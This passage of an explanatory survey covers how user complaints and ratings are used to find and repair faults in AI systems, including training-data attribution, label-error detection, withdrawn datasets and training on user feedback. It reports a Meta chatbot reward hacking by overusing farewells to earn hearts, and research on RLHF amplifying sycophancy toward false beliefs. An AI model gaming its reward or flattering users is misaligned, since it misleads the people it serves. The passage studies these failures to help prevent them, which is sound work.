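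Dozens of other reports were difficult to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask how someone would use the images. A stereotyped picture of a teacher, for example, might do more harm in a schoolbook than in a private experiment. Practitioners wanted reporters to rate how serious each problem was, and doubted that they could read large numbers of open-ended answers without better tools. The practitioners were imagining how they would use the reports, and the study did not follow any report through to a repair.

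The number of reports on a topic was a poor guide to its importance. Of 205 tags naming an affected group, 69% were about race or gender. Students who looked at more of the website's examples reported more harms per prompt, but they often submitted close variations on the examples. They also tried about five sets of prompts for every report they wrote. Unsuccessful attempts produced no report, so the reports alone cannot show how often the image generator produces harmful pictures.

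### Faults within personal conversations

Pooling reports is harder when a chatbot adapts to each user, because two people may effectively be using different systems. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that common tests miss some of the resulting harms because they send isolated requests to a model with no memory of the user. In one study it cites, a GPT model that personalised its suggestions was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people whose names are associated with Black Americans. Someone who got this recommendation might see nothing odd about it, and only comparing users would reveal the pattern.

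Other harms develop over one person's conversations with a chatbot. In Cha's example, a user at first likes getting food suggestions from their own culture but later sees them as stereotyping. The suggestions may not have changed, so an engineer who reran the latest request in a new chat could find nothing wrong. A report about such a problem needs to include the earlier conversation and explain how the user's view changed. Letting the chatbot learn what each person finds harmful might help, but Cha warns that people from minority groups would have to disclose more about themselves and do more of the correcting. The paper gives arguments and examples but does not measure how common these harms are.

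### When reporters disagree

Averaging reports or following the majority is a simple way to handle disagreement, but it can hide an objection held mostly by a small group. Suppose 100 people review an image, and 10 of them belong to the group it depicts. Eight of those 10 call it harmful, as do 9 of the other 90. A majority vote would dismiss the complaint because only 17% of reviewers object. Counting the groups separately shows that 80% of reviewers from the depicted group object, compared with 10% of the others.

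Something similar may have happened with WeAudit. Deng and colleagues paid 84 other people to check the students' reports, and on average about 80% of them could understand why the reporter saw a harm. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that those reporters came from marginalised groups with few members among the checkers.

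Averaging works best when reviewers judge the same question, are about equally qualified to do so, and make unrelated mistakes. If several pharmacists check whether a chatbot gave the right dose, combining their answers should cancel out some errors. But if most of the reviewers know nothing about medicine, they may outvote the pharmacists.

Members of a community may also lack the relevant knowledge. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i and showed them a maths problem about picking pineapples that ChatGPT or Gemini had written for local children. Most found it offensive because of the part that pineapple plantations played in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some "don't see it being biased". Many teachers in Hawai'i have recently moved from the mainland, and some participants had never heard of the traditional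 bamboo stamp shown in another example. Averaging the judgements of all Hawai'i's teachers would therefore mix informed judgements with those of people who had no reason to notice a problem.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that beginners could flag outputs and pass them to more experienced members of the community, who would record their reasons. This gives expertise more weight, but somebody has to decide who the experts are. The educators disagreed about who should be in charge. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The researchers have not tested the design in classrooms.

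Keeping groups apart makes sense when a fault affects them differently or when they have different knowledge, but it can hide disagreement within a group. In the invented example, 2 of the 10 people depicted did not object, and a report that "the group finds this harmful" would leave out their view. Cha also warns against treating everyone of one race or gender as if they experienced a chatbot the same way. Dividing people further, for example by income as well as race, reveals more differences but leaves fewer people in each group. Even with 10 people, an observed 80% is compatible with a true figure from about 44% to 97%. Testing many small groups also produces more false alarms unless the investigator requires stronger evidence for each.

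Reviewers sometimes seem to disagree only because some of them did not understand the report. When the WeAudit checkers could not see why an output was harmful, the reason they gave most often was that the report was unclear. Asking the reporter to explain takes less effort than recruiting more reviewers, and it may resolve the disagreement. If people still disagree, their written reasons can help a developer decide whether to correct an error, offer different behaviour to different users or leave the output alone. Several practitioners in the WeAudit study preferred the students' arguments to a bare vote for this reason.

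## Tracing complaints to training data and repairing the data

Finding that a system often fails, or fails one group more than others, does not identify the cause. If the fault lies in the training data, somebody has to find which of the thousands or billions of examples caused the failures, and deleting the wrong ones can make the model worse. Some tools trace a complaint back to the data. They can work very well on small models with planted errors, but are much less reliable on chatbots.

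### From a wrong total to wrong labels

*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing company that predicts which customers of an online shop are about to leave. The shop sees a chart of how many customers are predicted to leave. The company automatically copies its training data from the shop's web pages, so a new checkout step can cause it to record the wrong outcomes. The retrained model then predicts too few departures, and the shop complains about a sudden drop in the chart. The shop does not know which predictions are wrong or which training records caused them.

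The researchers' system, Rain, treats such an objection as a formal statement about the result of a database query. In a value complaint, the user states that a number in the result should be equal to, at least, or at most a given value. In a tuple complaint, the user states that a row should not be in the result. For example, a query might pair photographs of handwritten digits that the model classifies as the same digit, and the user could object to a 1 being paired with a 7. Users can make several complaints at once, including complaints about different queries that use the same model. Rain assumes that the query and the records it searches are correct, and looks for the fault only in the training labels.

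Its goal is to remove the fewest training examples that would resolve the complaint:

minimise |Δ| subject to c(Q(D; T ∖ Δ)) = true

Here T is the training set, Δ is the set of removed examples, D is the database, Q is the query's result after retraining, and c is the condition in the complaint. Removing as few examples as possible matters because a large enough deletion could satisfy many complaints but ruin the model.

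The obvious method, trying every possible deletion, requires retraining the model and rerunning the query each time. Each example can either stay or go, so n examples allow 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty examples would require about a million retrainings, and 300 would require more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Rain avoids most of this work by using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how removing one training example would change a model. Suppose a shop gives every customer the same estimated delivery time, θ, based on four past deliveries that took 1, 1, 1 and 9 days. If the loss for a delivery of y days is ℓ = (θ − y)², the average loss L is lowest at the mean, so θ is 3. Removing the 9-day delivery and retraining gives θ = 1.

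To estimate this change, give one example z a small extra weight, ε. The new best θ minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ), and at a minimum the slope is zero:

L′(θ) + ε ℓ′(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives:

L″(θ) × dθ/dε + ℓ′(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −ℓ′(z, θ) / L″(θ)

The slope ℓ′ measures how fast the example's loss changes with θ, and the curvature L″ measures how sharply the average loss over all the data rises as θ moves away from its fitted value. Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. For the 9-day delivery, the slope is 2 × (3 − 9) = −12 and the curvature is 2, so dθ/dε is 6. Multiplying by −1/4 gives a change of −1.5, so the estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 days, while the true answer is 1 day.

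The estimate is too small because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change and keeps the curvature from all four deliveries. Removing the 9 also removes a quarter of that curvature, so θ moves further than the formula predicts. For a mean, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which here is 4/3 × −1.5 = −2. With 1,000 deliveries, the two would differ by only 0.1%. The gap grows when many examples are removed at once, and removing half the data would make the true change twice the estimate.

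A model with many parameters has a list of slopes, called the gradient (∇), and a table of curvatures, called the Hessian (H). To connect an example to a complaint, Rain uses a function q that measures how far the result is from what the user expects:

score(z) = −∇q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

A positive score means that removing the example should bring the result closer to the user's expectation. If a customer says that deliveries take one day, q could be (θ − 1)². The 9-day delivery then scores 24 and each one-day delivery scores −8, so the 9-day delivery is the first record to check.

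### TwoStep and Holistic

This calculation requires a result that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but a count changes in whole steps because each customer is either included or not. Wu and colleagues propose two ways around this.

TwoStep first finds the fewest predictions it could change to satisfy the complaint, and treats those predictions as mistakes. It then uses influence functions to find the training examples that led to them. However, there are often many ways to satisfy a complaint. If the model predicts that 40 customers will leave and the shop says 50, changing any ten of the predictions that a customer will stay would correct the total. TwoStep may choose the wrong ten and trace those.

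Holistic replaces each yes-or-no prediction with the model's probability, pᵢ. The count becomes the sum of the probabilities, and a complaint that it should be X becomes:

q(θ) = (Σᵢ pᵢ(θ) − X)²

Holistic treats more complicated queries in the same way. For example, "A and B" becomes the product of two probabilities, and "not A" becomes 1 minus a probability. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the parts as independent even when they are not. The method does not require guessing which individual predictions are wrong.

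Both methods train the model, rank the examples, delete the top ten and repeat, so finding 100 bad examples takes about ten rounds. Retraining between rounds limits the error from estimating the effect of many removals at once.

### Why one total can beat hundreds of corrections

Wu and colleagues planted wrong labels in four datasets: Enron emails, handwritten digits, census data on income, and pairs of publication records. They compared Rain with two methods that ignore complaints. One ranks training examples by their loss, and the other by how much removing an example would raise its own loss. They measured recall, the share of planted errors a method had found by each point in its list, and averaged it into a score on which a perfect list gets 1. The table shows the results for three kinds of planted error, each with a single complaint about a count.

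| Planted error | Highest loss | Influence on own loss | TwoStep | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the matching publication pairs labelled "no match" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Every email containing "deal" labelled spam | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Every email containing "http" labelled spam | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Ranking by loss did badly because the errors were systematic. A few wrong labels get a high loss because they don't fit the pattern the model has learned. But if half the matching pairs are labelled "no match", the model starts to learn the mistake, and the loss on the wrong labels is no longer unusually high. Holistic did worst on the "http" emails, where the rule had changed few labels because 76% of the emails were already labelled spam.

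In another test, the researchers labelled 10% of the training images of the digit 1 as 7. Holistic scored about 1 with a single complaint about the number of 1s, while TwoStep needed more than 200 individually corrected predictions to reach 0.87. A total reflects the combined effect of the wrong labels on all predictions, including those for images that nobody has checked, whereas a corrected prediction shows only what went wrong with one image.

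Combining complaints can also narrow the search. When the planted errors affected low-income men aged 40 to 50, Holistic found them more effectively with two complaints, one about men and one about that age group, than with either alone. TwoStep and the loss ranking found none of the errors.

The complaints in most of these tests stated the exact correct value, which a real customer would seldom know. Holistic still worked fairly well when the stated value was too high or too low, as long as it was on the correct side of the model's answer. When it was on the wrong side, Holistic searched for examples whose removal would make the result worse. A customer who wrongly believes a number is too high could therefore lead engineers to delete sound data. Most of the experiments also used simple linear models, which suit influence functions much better than a chatbot does.

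### Tracing the behaviour of language models

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. This is usually untrue of neural networks, because their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions and developers rarely train them to a minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the usual mathematical fixes change what the estimate measures. Retraining is also partly random, which makes the true effect of one example hard to measure.

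They tested three versions of the method on small models similar to GPT-2, using cases where they knew which data mattered. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence contained the pattern or fact.

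For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences the method selected were of the right kind. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. The figure was also low for facts, at most 35% for a model trained on openly licensed text and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, one version of the method mostly selected sentences that mentioned only one half of a fact, such as Paris but not France.

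Some of these apparent misses may be relevant, since a model could learn about "himself" partly from "The boy hurt his knee". But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the method could lead people to blame or remove the wrong data. Their rankings also relied on comparing a right sentence with a wrong one, and for two of the four grammatical patterns the right sentence alone was not enough. Users supply something like this pair when they correct an answer, but not when they only give a thumbs-down.

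The surest way to check whether suspected data caused a problem is to remove it and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of computation. Even for research on grammar in small models, the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU hours. Without such a check, the choice of attribution method can affect who gets blamed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

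A model's broad habits may not come from a small set of training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of every question. They used several methods to rank the examples by how responsible each seemed for a habit, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model produce such phrases less often.

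Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the habits. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning on chats would bring that character out. Their model was an approximation trained on 1% of the full fine-tuning data, so the result may not hold for a complete chatbot.

The same methods worked much better when the bad data came from a distinct source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. They then had another language model score the examples. Of the 6,000 it scored highest, 97% were the bad advice, and removing them eliminated the problem. Removing examples picked by an influence function reduced the rate only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9%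 for random removal. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also had success with deliberately bad training sets by tracing a general concept such as "evil" instead of particular answers.

Such a fault can also arise by accident. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied an earlier model, OLMo 2, after its developers had trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The training had made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for answers from before and after this training, and calculated the average difference. They then calculated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and looked for pairs where it was similar to that average.

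In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer fulfilled an objectionable request and the rejected one refused it. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without lowering scores on the general tests. Searching the full dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model grade the pairs.

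### Ways to repair the data

Once engineers find a bad example, they can correct its label, remove it, add better data, give it less weight or try to make the trained model forget it. Suppose the shop discovers that a delivery recorded as taking 9 days really took 2. With the correct record, its estimate would be 1.25 days. The table shows how close each repair brings the estimate to that figure.

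| Repair | New estimate (days) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the 9 as 2 | 1.25 | The right answer |
| Remove the 9 | 1 | Confidence that the record is wrong |
| Add four more one-day deliveries | 2 | New, reliable data |
| Halve the weight of the 9 | About 2.1 | A sensible choice of weight |
| Unlearn the 9 with one influence-function step | 1.5 | The trained model, but no retraining |

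Relabelling an example keeps the rest of the record, which is useful when examples are scarce, but somebody has to know the correct label. Removing the example is simpler. Adding data can help when there is no existing record to correct. Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by a chosen number, so a weight of zero is the same as removal.

For chatbots, changing the answer in a training example can work much better than deleting the example, because the rewritten example teaches the desired behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four open models express uncertainty more often when a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing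 the answers with expressions of uncertainty made the models express uncertainty more often, and the effect was larger than that of rewriting random examples.

The OLMo 2 study supports the same conclusion. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the suspect pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for removing the pairs, though the model became slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had generated the training answers, and dropping the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. If many bad examples share a source, removing the source can be more effective than judging each example.

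Rewriting can also overcorrect. When Luo and colleagues used it to make a model refuse harmful requests, the model's score on one safety test rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Engineers who checked only the original complaint would have missed the drop.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data achieves this but may take too much computation for a large model. Faster methods adjust the existing parameters but can leave traces of the data. In the delivery example, a single step based on the influence function moves the estimate only to 1.5 days, so part of the 9's effect remains.

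The effects of filtering data before training can be harder to undo than refusals taught to a finished model, which users of an open model can remove by fine-tuning it. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on papers on the subject. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but still scored noticeably lower on a test of it than the unfiltered model had. But developers can only filter out data they have already identified as a problem, and complaints from users usually arrive after training.

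### Label-error detection and human review

A dataset's owner can also search for wrong labels before anyone complains. Confident learning does this by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. The owner first trains the model on part of the data and has it predict labels for the rest, then repeats this with different parts, so that the model never judges an example it has trained on. The method estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, which gives a total number of errors to look for. It then flags that many examples, starting with the lowest value of:

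margin = p(given label) − highest p(any other label)

If a photograph is labelled "cheetah" but the model gives cheetah a probability of 0.05 and tiger 0.90, the margin is −0.85, so the label is highly suspect.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) flagged likely label errors in ten well-known datasets that researchers use to measure accuracy, and suggested another label for each flagged example. Five online workers reviewed each of the flagged examples chosen for checking. They saw typical examples of the given and suggested labels, then chose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the rate varied widely.

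| Test set | Flags reviewed | Errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 (20%) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 (73%) |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) |
| AudioSet (sound recordings) | 307 | 275 (90%) |

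An owner who automatically deleted every flagged digit in MNIST would remove 85 good labels to get rid of 15 bad ones. False alarms often involved unusual examples, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. These may be the examples a model most needs to recognise unusual cases.

A confirmed error does not always have an obvious correction. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, 1,428 were images for which a majority of reviewers agreed with the suggested label, though even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong. For the rest, reviewers thought both the original and suggested labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree.

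Northcutt and colleagues estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the ten test sets. The true figure could be higher because people reviewed only flagged examples. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models they compared, but larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels. On ImageNet, a smaller model would have outperformed a larger one on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images had risen by 6%. A team that tests a repair on faulty labels could therefore reject a better model.

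### Sending objections to the right people

People who use published data may notice errors they don't have permission to correct. *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the European Central Bank handles this for its database of about seven million current shares, bonds and investment funds. Data quality managers at national central banks review suspicious records and confirm or correct them. The researchers trained a classifier on a log of more than a million past changes to predict which new records would need correction.

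If data users find a problem that the classifier missed, they can tell the data quality managers, who pass it to the team of statisticians and data scientists responsible for the database. The team verifies that the classifier did not flag the record, then investigates why by examining similar training examples, the features that influenced the prediction, and simple rules that approximate the classifier's behavior. A single report can therefore lead the team to correct the record and improve how it detects similar errors.

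The classifier's reliability depended on the kind of error. In the main test, managers had changed 96% of the records it flagged for a wrong issue date, but only 41% of those flagged for a wrong amount outstanding and 6% of those flagged for a wrong coupon date (the date on which a bond pays interest). Most of the logged changes came from a tool for correcting many records at once. When tested on corrections from the tool for reviewing individual records, the classifier found none of the wrong issue dates, coupon dates or maturity dates. A large log of past corrections can therefore be poor training data if people made most of them in a different setting from the one where the classifier will be used.

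The system decides what managers should see first by multiplying the probability of an error by the value of the security. A 10% chance of an error in a €5 billion bond issue would rank above a 90% chance in a €100 million one, because the products are €500 million and €90 million. This suits a central bank that wants accurate totals, but an investor in the smaller bond might wait a long time for a correction. Managers can also learn of such an error when a data user objects.

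### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Other withdrawn datasets have survived in copies, as the autism photographs did, and so have models trained on them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of images of people that their creators withdrew in 2019 after criticism. In a 20% sample of the papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or datasets and models derived from it, they found 54 uses in papers published in 2020, and in a similar sample for DukeMTMC they found 73. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two other websites. They could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

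The datasets' owners had also given users little reason to stop using them. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website contained only filler text. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but the explanation did not appear in official channels. Peng and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators, its users and conference organisers share responsibility for it after its release. A clear notice would at least give a journal or conference grounds to reject work that uses the data.

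Objections to a dataset can be slow to reach its copies and the models trained on it, as happened with LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images with captions. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), a user reported an entry with a caption suggesting child abuse in August 2022, and one of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023. That December, Stanford researchers reported 3,226 suspected instances of child abuse material in the dataset. LAION, the nonprofit that created it, then took it down.

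LAION released a cleaned version eight months later, with 2,236 links removed. It also removed some personal photographs of children after Human Rights Watch (2024) found images of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that people with old copies can compare them with the new version and delete the links that are missing from it. But 404 Media had pointed out that someone looking for the illegal images could find them by making the same comparison. LAION said that many of the links probably no longer worked, which would reduce this risk.

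Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. When LAION released the new version, Stanford researcher David Thiel called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse images. His group had identified an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. That version remained easily available until that week, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

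A derived model can also become more widely used than the dataset. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available for download since 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the charity found nearly 680 images in it of known or suspected abusive material involving children. After the charity sent a removal notice, the download site no longer offered the images. But of the 50 research projects connected with NudeNet that the charity reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used a classifier trained on them. The charity wants anyone who distributes a dataset or a model to give users a way to report illegal content.

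## Training on ratings, and how it produces flattery

Developers can also use feedback without tracing it to a cause, including clicks that come with no explanation, by training a chatbot to give more of the answers that users rate highly and fewer of those they rate badly. But people sometimes like an answer because it flatters or agrees with them, and training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot to flatter and agree.

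### From a heart to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction, which they measured by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of answers that a user marked with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. The researchers therefore chose the heart, which users add by pressing and holding a message.

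Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. A model trained on that data could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart", so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest request, the chatbot's answer and a label, y, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart.

They then trained a reward model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, to output the probability p of a heart. Its loss was:

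L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This is the snow office's loss again, because only the term for what actually happened counts.

Adding hearts to the training data makes p too high as a forecast. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training data but about 1 to 999 in real use, so a p of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This doesn't matter when the model is only used to rank answers, because their order stays the same.

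The labels are a more serious problem, because a 0 can mean either that the answer was bad or only that the user never sends hearts. Users also tend not to reward refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering out such examples made little difference. The model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It gave higher scores to warm, encouraging messages, many of them farewells, so its score mostly measured tone.

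It nevertheless predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether a new version would get more hearts.

### From the reward model to new weights

Meta started with a larger Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the best-scoring answer more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point. Training took about 10,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 examples.

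Two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, learned from the judgements of trained annotators. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

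| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

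The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. The aggressive version's gain is much clearer, but it is only 280 extra hearts per million answers, while the training could change the tone of every answer. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. It is easier to interpret through the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for learning from choices between two answers:

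P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If every pair of answers differed by the average gap of 0.25, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness, although the paper's introduction reports that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, though in one of their examples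 it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The researchers suggest, but have not tested, counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. This would allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

### Learning from single marks

A developer can also train a chatbot directly on good and bad marks, without a reward model. Many methods need a choice between two answers to the same request, but a thumbs-down usually concerns one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a loss for such unpaired marks. They named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For one marked answer, the loss is:

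good mark: L = λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad mark: L = λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

where r = ln(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The terms are:

- x is the request and y is the answer.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it.
- r is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
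- z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model now tends to give, and measures how far it has moved from the original.
- σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly further changes stop mattering.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) marks.

Suppose a user gives a good mark to a short answer, and training has raised the answer's probability from 1% to 4%. Then r is ln 4, or about 1.39. If z₀ is 0.4, β is 0.5 and both weights are 1, β(r − z₀) is about 0.49, σ is 0.62 and the loss is 0.38. If the user had given a bad mark, the loss would be 0.62, and training would push the answer's probability down. Lowering it to 0.25% would reduce the loss to 0.29 if z₀ stayed the same.

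The reference point z₀ discourages crude changes to the model. If r rises for a good answer only because the model has drifted just as far in general, z₀ rises too and the loss does not fall. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad marks. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend that the total weight of the good marks be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 1,000 good marks and 10,000 bad ones, each bad mark could have a weight (λ_U) of 1 and each good mark a weight (λ_D) of 10 to 15. They removed 90% of the good examples from one dataset, adjusted the weights and still got better results than with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs. In another test, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, and one trained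 with DPO scored 40.0%.

Most of these examples came from pairs that the researchers had split up, treating the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. The results therefore don't show how well KTO handles thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, who choose when to rate. KTO gives little influence to marks that strongly conflict with what the model has learned, which protects it from some mistaken clicks but can also make it ignore difficult, correct examples. When people disagree about two answers and good and bad marks have equal weight, KTO favours the majority's choice, even if that is the flattering answer.

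### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training can magnify such a preference. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and the paper concentrates on agreement with false beliefs. In an idealised version of training on a reward model, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

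old probability × e^(kR)

Here R is the answer's reward and k is how strongly training pursues it. In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its reward is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If k is 5, agreeing answers gain a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, over correcting ones, and their new share is:

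(0.2 × 7.6) / (0.2 × 7.6 + 0.8) ≈ 65%

A 60% preference among raters has made the chatbot agree with the false belief more than three times as often. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have reduced agreement to about 3%. Training makes whichever kind of answer earns more reward more common, and a larger k makes the change larger. If the original model never agreed with the false belief, the trained model wouldn't either.

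Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion, to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, so rewards based on human preferences can also encourage honesty.

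The paper suggests that the bias may be worse when the person who wrote a request also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. An independent annotator who does not hold the belief has less reason to reward an answer that agrees with it. The researchers present this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage and keep agreement at 20%. The penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, and the chatbot might learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers prove that their version changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they have not tried it in a full training run.

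### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

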